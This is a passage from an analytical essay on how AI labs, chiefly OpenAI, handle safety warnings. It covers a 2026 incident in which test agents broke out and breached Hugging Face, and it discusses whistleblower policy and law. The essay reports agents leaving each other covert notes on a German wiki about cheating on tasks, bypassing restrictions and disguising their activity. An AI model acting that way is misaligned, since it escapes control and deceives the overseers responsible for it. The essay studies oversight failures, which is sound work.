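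Nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach while it was happening. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The alert on 19 July came only because agents were breaking into more of OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, which showed that the two companies had been investigating the same incident.

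Almost all of this timeline comes from OpenAI, which published it when the company already faced a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). The 27 June advice is embarrassing enough that OpenAI is unlikely to have invented it. But the blogger Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*) pointed out that OpenAI included essentially none of its employees' reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether the on-call staff weighed the risk or followed a routine.

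OpenAI brought in outside investigators from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the company limited their investigation to roughly the week of the breach and gave them only a few days in its offices. So no independent investigator has checked what the team saw in May.

### Two employees write to executives

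Some months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The workers said no extra security measures followed. The emails became public in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, a New York Times story by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman published on 29 September 2026.

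In the full story, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted, two OpenAI employees also said that staff had been raising concerns about the tests for months. Others had asked about weaknesses in the kind of software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. The two employees said that each time, somebody dismissed the concern or acted on it too slowly.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company takes any security concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues. He also said the company needed to move faster and had slowed some of its AI development. His reply, as the Times printed it, doesn't mention the emails. It also doesn't really contradict the employees, who complained that reporting had achieved nothing, not that they had nowhere to report.

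The evidence that employees gave a warning and executives answered with a deadline is fairly strong, because the Times saw the messages. The claim that nothing changed depends on workers who spoke anonymously because they weren't allowed to talk to the press. The Times has also disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

It is less clear whether heeding the warning would have prevented the breach. The employees complained about monitoring in general, and the published account doesn't show that they foresaw agents working together to escape. OpenAI says the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This supports the employees' view that better monitoring was worth having, but we don't know whether they asked for anything like that system.

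Outsiders who reported security flaws to OpenAI described similar treatment. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron showed that they could break into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security research nonprofit, reported a serious flaw through OpenAI's official programme. He said the report reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who were all responsive. OpenAI then fixed the flaw. Most outsiders don't have friends at OpenAI, so the same report from someone else could easily have stayed in the queue.

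### The agents on a German wiki

Staff may also have known about a second group of agents that had set up a message board, this time on the public internet. From late May, OpenAI agents working on ordinary web-search tasks left notes on DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers. NDTV's *Rogue OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, a Reuters story of 4 September, described more than 15,000 edits in which agents shared ways to cheat on tasks, bypass OpenAI's restrictions and disguise what they were doing. Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, had found the edits in late August.

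Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of this "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The researchers thought some staff had known since June. The timeline in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows visits to the site from OpenAI's internet addresses on 21 and 22 June, and the agents' activity dying out on 22 June.

The date of the wiki's discovery matters. If officials first heard about it in August, OpenAI failed to disclose it, but the information came too late to prevent the breach. If staff found the wiki on 21 June and stopped the agents, somebody at OpenAI knew about a message board six days before the 27 June alert and more than two weeks before the tests restarted.

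The June evidence is suggestive but circumstantial. The agents' task may have ended that day, and a visit to the site doesn't prove that the visitor understood what was on it. OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September without saying when it had learned of it, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026) and Nolan. Four days later, Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked the company in a letter when it had learned.

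Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face breach would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki. Reporting it internally could also have helped. If somebody understood the wiki by 5 July, they could have told the leaders who were dealing with the server that day that agents elsewhere had also been leaving each other notes. That might have shown the leaders that the server was only part of the problem.

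Four people told Reuters that after the breach, investigators who tried to widen the inquiry met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident, but that denial doesn't cover the other colleagues. Nolan also wrote that executives had pressed employees to keep quiet about the wiki, but NDTV's copy of the Reuters story doesn't include that claim.

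OpenAI also said the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so didn't belong in a report on that breach. The two groups of agents had separate tasks and used different sites, but the similarity in their behaviour is more useful to somebody trying to prevent a recurrence.

Dozens of members of Congress, led by Representative Greg Casar, had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic about other cases in a letter on 10 August. According to Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), both companies sent some information, but neither was as open as the letter had requested. Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's reply, which left out the wiki, a cover-up. The omission is hard to defend, but the public evidence doesn't show who decided on it or why.

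### Where each signal was lost

A warning can prevent harm only if somebody sees the problem and reports it, somebody else passes the report to a person with the power to act, and that person acts. OpenAI seems to have lost signals at each of these steps.

| Failure | Where it happened | Which of Reason's conditions bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Not seen | The agents' first notes in May, and the breach from 11 to 13 July | None |
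| Not reported | Possibly the team in May, and possibly staff who visited the wiki | Ease, if they didn't know where to send a report |
| Reported but not escalated | The findings of 27 June | Feedback, in the form of lessons for other teams |
| Escalated but overruled | The two employees' emails, and possibly the request for a wider inquiry | Separation, if it also covers people responsible for the release date |

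Reason's conditions can't help with events that nobody sees. Agents wrote their first known file to the server on 20 April, five weeks before any team is known to have noticed their activity. Only better monitoring, which the two employees had asked for, would have revealed the agents' activity during those weeks. If the employees' account is right, later signals may have gone unseen partly because executives overruled a warning.

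The placement of the May team is a guess, because the team may have told someone OpenAI doesn't mention. If it stayed quiet, fear could be the reason, but there is no evidence for that. The team may also have thought, like the Dutch chemical operators, that what it saw was nothing new. Senator Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

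The team may also not have known whom to tell. OpenAI says agents' misbehaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. A security team looks for intruders, and a team that trains models may see an agent's odd behaviour as a training problem, so each can assume the other is dealing with it. OpenAI now plans to send what employees notice through the same escalation process as automated alerts. In early September it was also developing a framework for reporting misalignment incidents, according to Nolan.

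On 27 June, software raised the first alarm and staff then explained it. Indemnity and confidentiality mattered little, because nobody had to admit a mistake to report that agents had built a message board. OpenAI's failure was that it didn't pass the lessons on to everybody. If it had circulated a short note after the May observation, the on-call staff in June would have known that agents had already reached the internet. If it had kept reports in one shared file, leaders could have learned of the message board in July by searching it. Three related reports are easier to pick out after a breach than among hundreds of others beforehand, but a search for "message board" would not have taken long.

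The employees who wrote to executives pose a harder problem for Reason's list, because they reported their concerns and got an answer with a reason. If the only test is whether staff report, the system worked. Barkett and colleagues found the same pattern in three cases (Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Boeing's 737 MAX), where people raised concerns through the proper channels and managers followed proper procedure in overruling them. The researchers recommend that an organization document safety objections, answer them in writing and escalate them outside the management chain that is under pressure to deliver.

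The two employees already had a written answer, so escalation is the part of this advice that would have helped them most. An AI lab would have to extend Reason's condition of separation so that someone who isn't responsible for the release date also judges warnings about rushed tests. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee could do this. Senator Blumenthal asked when the committee had learned of the breaches and whether OpenAI had rejected any of its recommendations. It isn't publicly known whether the employees' emails ever reached the committee.

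## How well do AI labs' reporting channels meet Reason's conditions?

OpenAI publishes its procedure for handling warnings like those emails, so outsiders can check what the company is supposed to do with them. In October 2024 it became the first frontier AI developer to release its internal whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a non-profit that advises AI staff on raising concerns and campaigns for labs to publish their policies. In January 2026 OpenAI replaced the three-page original with a 13-page version.

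The other labs have published less. Anthropic lists three main channels through which staff can report safety concerns, with confidentiality protections, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of an index comparing AI companies on safety. Anthropic gave the institute more detail in a survey, including whom its policy covers and which technical measures protect confidentiality. But the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) lists the policy itself as non-public. By January 2026 Anthropic had released a separate policy for reports that it had broken its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling more dangerous models. Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies.

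AIWI thinks this makes it unlikely that the other labs have stronger systems than OpenAI. That is a guess, since a company can have a good system and keep its documents private. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, so the faults outsiders can find in its policy don't show that other labs do better.

### Protection for critics, but not clearly for mistakes

In its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) promises not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. Good faith means a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that an AI safety concern needs more attention. OpenAI counts subtle punishments, such as deliberately isolating someone, as retaliation, but not "honest feedback or performance management". That exception seems reasonable, but a manager could use it to justify giving someone a poor review for reporting a concern.

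This promise does much less for people who report their own mistakes than for those who accuse a colleague or dispute a decision. If an engineer switches off a safety filter for a test, forgets to restore it and later reports the mistake, OpenAI has promised not to punish her for the report, but the promise doesn't cover leaving the filter off.

A researcher who accidentally breached OpenAI's AI safety policies would probably be safe from discipline, because the company's examples of misconduct include only intentional breaches of those policies. But its examples of security misconduct include "mishandling restricted data", with no distinction between accident and intent. If she had accidentally given a model access to the wrong files, she would have to guess which example applied.

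In October 2026, OpenAI's research leaders said they would "continue to be extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes", in a post quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. British Airways gave its crews a similar assurance but also told them the test for when forgiveness ended, which was based on what a reasonably prudent colleague would have done. OpenAI's leaders gave their assurance while publicly defending three dismissals and included no such test.

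Even the written promise may be hard to enforce. US technology companies usually employ people "at will", so managers can dismiss them for almost any reason. AIWI points out that an internal policy creates no enforceable right unless the company says so explicitly and doesn't disclaim it in the employment contract. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it too has rules against retaliation, but outsiders can't check whether those rules cover honest mistakes.

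### Who sees the name and who judges the report

According to OpenAI (2026), the company has run an anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line, since April 2024. Staff can report in writing or by voice. OpenAI says it cannot see metadata that would identify them, and it can ask them questions through the same line. Being able to ask questions removes the worst weakness of anonymous reports, provided the sender comes back to answer.

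Named reports get weaker protection. OpenAI shares what the reporter says, including the names of those involved, with a limited number of people who need to know. In the European Union, it promises not to reveal a reporter's identity beyond authorized staff without consent, unless the law requires it. The policy includes no such promise for staff in the United States.

OpenAI's Compliance team manages the Integrity Line and coordinates the review of reports. The company's lawyers had a larger role under the 2024 policy, which AIWI considered a conflict of interest because their duty is to protect the company. The change is an improvement, although AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is of the lawyers, the personnel department and executives. In misconduct cases, the investigator shares the findings with "the appropriate manager" and they agree on the outcome and any discipline,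 so investigation and discipline are not fully separate.

OpenAI handles AI safety concerns differently. Compliance consults relevant experts but doesn't carry out what OpenAI considers a formal investigation. It aims to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Compliance can escalate the concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or it can conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision and that the appropriate people are already involved.

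The two employees whose warnings about monitoring conflicted with a release deadline could have received that second answer, since executives had read the emails and were presumably entitled to decide. Checking who made a decision will catch a junior manager who exceeds their authority, but it is a poor way to catch a senior manager who decides too hastily. AIWI found no way in the policy for a reporter to appeal or to go directly to the board committee.

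### Deadlines for misconduct, none for safety

OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and to give an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. The 2024 policy left feedback entirely to OpenAI's discretion, and AIWI counted the new deadlines among the most important improvements. But the deadlines appear only in the misconduct procedure. For AI safety concerns, OpenAI says that Compliance will follow up and tell the reporter when the review has finished, but gives no timeframe.

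OpenAI has another channel with deadlines, but it covers only what models do. The company announced it on 16 September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on model behaviour from the previous six months. According to ITPro, OpenAI described its earlier disclosures of such findings as ad hoc and less frequent than ideal.

Any employee can flag a suspected case and ask OpenAI to publish it. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, what they still don't know and whether anyone outside the company was affected. Technical staff decide whether to publish. Gulf News describes three tracks:

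| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, and may involve notifying other organizations or a broader safety review | None |

This is better feedback than most hospitals give. A researcher whose report appears within two weeks knows that somebody read it, and colleagues who have never reported anything can see the result too. Nobody has to confess or accuse anyone, because the reports are about the model. But a breach of another company's systems would almost certainly go on the track with no timetable, so staff may wait longest to hear about the most serious events. A monthly note to the person who reported the case would help, without requiring OpenAI to publish anything early.

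The framework does not deal with cancelled tests or overruled testers, which still fall under the Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI says staff should use that policy to escalate safety concerns "that are not being addressed through discussion and collaboration". If the engineer restores her filter on Monday morning, her team has addressed the problem, so she has no obvious reason to tell Compliance. Nobody on other teams then learns that filters can stay off all weekend.

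For misconduct alone, OpenAI's policy lets staff report to managers, Compliance, the personnel department, lawyers, security investigators or the Integrity Line. OpenAI says that whoever receives a concern will pass it to someone who can resolve it. That rule is sensible for staff who already know they have something to report, but it does little for those who can't tell whether a forgotten filter is a safety concern, a security breach or nothing at all.

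### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires frontier AI developers to give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. The right-hand column below draws on OpenAI's written policy and AIWI's comparison of that policy with the law's requirements.

| SB 53 requires | What OpenAI's policy contains |
|---|---|
| An anonymous internal channel | The Integrity Line |
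| Protection from retaliation | Yes |
| Freedom to report to outside authorities | Yes, with a link to the California attorney general |
| Monthly progress updates to the reporter | One update within 30 days and a notice at the end, for misconduct |
| Quarterly reports to officers and directors | Nothing |
| Yearly notice to staff of their rights | Nothing |
| A separate route when senior leaders are accused | A general check for conflicts of interest |

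If a review lasts five months, a reporter in California should hear something about five times. OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns guarantees the reporter only the last of those messages. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may well do more in practice than it has written down, but staff can only base their decision to report on what they know.

SB 53 applies to "covered employees", those responsible for dealing with critical safety risks. OpenAI lets everyone use its channel, including staff who don't work on safety. The Act is mainly about catastrophic risks and breaches of its own rules, so a lab could meet every requirement in the table and still have no routine way to collect near-misses.

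Its future is also uncertain. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes a package of bills in the US House of Representatives. The package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of Lori Trahan, one of the package's two authors. Saxena lists risk plans, incident reports and outside verification among the duties in those rules, but no internal channel for staff. The other author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a floor vote in December 2026.

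### The federal whistleblower bill

Obernolte also co-sponsors the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect staff directly. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

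The bill would forbid retaliation against current and former employees and contractors who disclose security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. They would be protected as long as they reasonably believe what they report.

The last of these would fill a gap. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the letter to argue for a stronger federal law. Koch is one of AIWI's leaders, so the paper is advocacy, but the gap is real. There is another gap in Dodd-Frank, the 2010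 law on financial regulation. The Supreme Court has ruled that its ban on retaliation does not protect people who report only inside their company and not to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against bills containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the bills could expose trade secrets.

If the bill passed, it could protect a tester who disclosed that her lab had ignored a dangerous result. The engineer with the filter needs different protection, because she fears punishment for her mistake rather than for disclosing it.

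### Three dismissals and a resignation

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

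Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was being dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denied. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports these accounts. On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They said communications about the dismissals had chilled a culture in which staff could disagree openly about safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

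OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said the decisions were unrelated to raising safety concerns and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising them. It declined to discuss individual cases.

The public record doesn't show which side is right. Some of it favours OpenAI. On 10 September Balesni posted that he worked there and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. Both kept their jobs for weeks afterwards, so open criticism alone doesn't seem to have been enough to get someone dismissed. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but in November it signed a new agreement with METR. Other facts favour the dismissed employees. The alleged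 offence involved the organization that had just documented OpenAI's most embarrassing failure. By Korbak's account, he never received specific allegations that he could answer.

How these three cases affect future reporting depends more on what the remaining staff believe happened than on what actually happened. O'Leary and Chappell warned that disciplining one reporter can silence others. OpenAI's staff know that three safety researchers lost their jobs over contact with outsiders, but the public explanations don't make clear what contact was off limits. Pilots in ASAP can look up what would disqualify them from protection. OpenAI could publish a similar list of what staff may share with outside assessors without discussing anyone's personnel file.

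An earlier case had the same effect. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the accusation.

AIWI also cites research that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that internal reporting may therefore be riskier than external reporting. That doesn't follow without knowing how many people reported internally and suffered no retaliation. If 95% of all whistleblowers start by reporting internally, a 90% share of the retaliation cases would make internal reporting less than half as risky as external reporting.

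AIWI also says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies. This is plausible, given how few of those policies are public, but the claim also supports AIWI's campaign to have them published. Comparing the number of reports to OpenAI's Integrity Line before and after October would be a useful check, but AIWI found no commitment in OpenAI's policy to report such figures to the board, the staff or the public.

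Resignations are weaker evidence about reporting channels, because people can also leave over a company's direction. David Robinson's is an exception. He resigned from OpenAI around the time of the dismissals, after three and a half years in which he oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz, he wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never had a colleague with experience of keeping aeroplanes flying safely or nuclear reactors from melting down. He couldn't know everyone's background in a large company, but Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of his criticism "substantial and correct". If they are right, the people designing OpenAI's reporting channels may never have worked with a good one.

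### How a lab differs from an airline

An AI researcher may have far more money at stake than a pilot. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and risked losing nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned, because he would not sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Equity that hasn't yet vested is easier to lose, since employees normally forfeit it when their job ends.

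Suppose a researcher has $2 million of unvested equity and thinks a report has a 0.5% chance of ending her employment. Her expected loss is $10,000, not counting her salary or reputation. If she hears about a dismissal and raises her estimate to 2%, the loss becomes $40,000. Her equity also gives her a reason to keep quiet even if her job is safe, as a safety bonus for a clean record does, but with more money at stake. If a report delays a model and the company's value falls by 1%, she loses $20,000 on paper, and so does each colleague with the same holding.

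Aviation mostly avoids the problem of secrecy. A pilot can tell NASA about a confusing chart without revealing anything valuable to her airline's competitors. An AI near-miss may involve an unreleased model, a training method or a way to get past a safeguard. OpenAI distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures to the authorities. In July 2024 whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could have penalized staff for raising concerns with federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. The current policy explicitly allows such reports, without notice to the company. It does not mention an independent body like NASA or CHIRP, because the industry has none.

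OpenAI's new outside assessors don't fill that role. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo will have a team of six there for four months. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. These terms are a reasonable safeguard for a short technical study, and the team may well hear about near-misses. But staff would be reporting them to people who leave after four months and whose job is to assess models.

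Small teams also make confidentiality harder to provide. Even without metadata, a report to the Integrity Line can be traced to a tester if only five people could have written it. Indemnity therefore matters more to that tester than to a cabin crew member at an airline with thousands of them.

Deadlines also give AI labs a reason to resist reports. When ASRS sends an alert about a chart, the airline loses almost nothing by fixing the chart. At an AI lab, a report that an evaluation was rushed can delay a product the whole company is waiting for, and the person who receives the report may be responsible for the launch date.

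Labs have one advantage over airlines in offering indemnity. A pilot needs protection from the FAA as well as from her employer, and it took laws and agreements with unions to provide both. For most mistakes an AI researcher makes at work, only the company is likely to punish her, so it could promise indemnity on its own at any time.

### A channel that would meet all five conditions

The example of the engineer and the forgotten filter can illustrate how a channel that met all five of Reason's conditions might work. Each part of such a channel exists somewhere in aviation, rail, health care or the labs' own policies, but nobody has tried combining them at an AI lab.

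1. She restores the filter and fills in one short form, which covers model behaviour, evaluations, safeguards and decisions alike. She doesn't have to decide which category applies or whether anybody did wrong. If the filter were still off, she would call the on-call staff first.
2. Her employment contract says that the company will not dismiss her, withhold her equity or mark down her appraisal over an honest mistake that she reports within 72 hours, the limit in Danish aviation. It lists the exclusions, such as sabotage, falsified results and deliberate concealment. Somebody outside her management line decides doubtful cases and gives reasons in writing.
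3. The form goes to a safety office that answers to the board's safety committee. One of its analysts knows her name, phones her and gives managers an account without it. The office has no say in pay or discipline, and no part of its budget or bonuses depends on a release date.
4. If she distrusts that office, she can send the same form to an outside collector that several labs pay for. Its staff have signed the labs' secrecy agreements, and her contract names the collector as somebody she may talk to. When the problem isn't urgent, the collector waits until it has similar reports from two labs before warning the others, so that readers can't easily tell where the first came from.
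5. She gets an acknowledgement within two working days and an update every month until the case closes. The office puts a short account, with nothing to identify her, in a file that every team can search. If it decides to change nothing, it tells her why.
6. If her report concerned a rushed test and not a filter, the office could send it to the board committee, which would have to answer in writing before the release. The executive who set the date could argue the case for going ahead but could not close the report.

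The outside collector is the hardest part to set up, because rival companies would have to agree on it and trust it with their secrets. Money should not be an obstacle, since CHIRP's annual spending is much less than the value of the equity Kokotajlo risked by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. OpenAI could build most of the internal part from its existing anonymous line and a process that can publish simple cases within days. Anthropic may already have more of the internal part than outsiders can see. Google DeepMind and Meta could start by publishing what they promise their staff.
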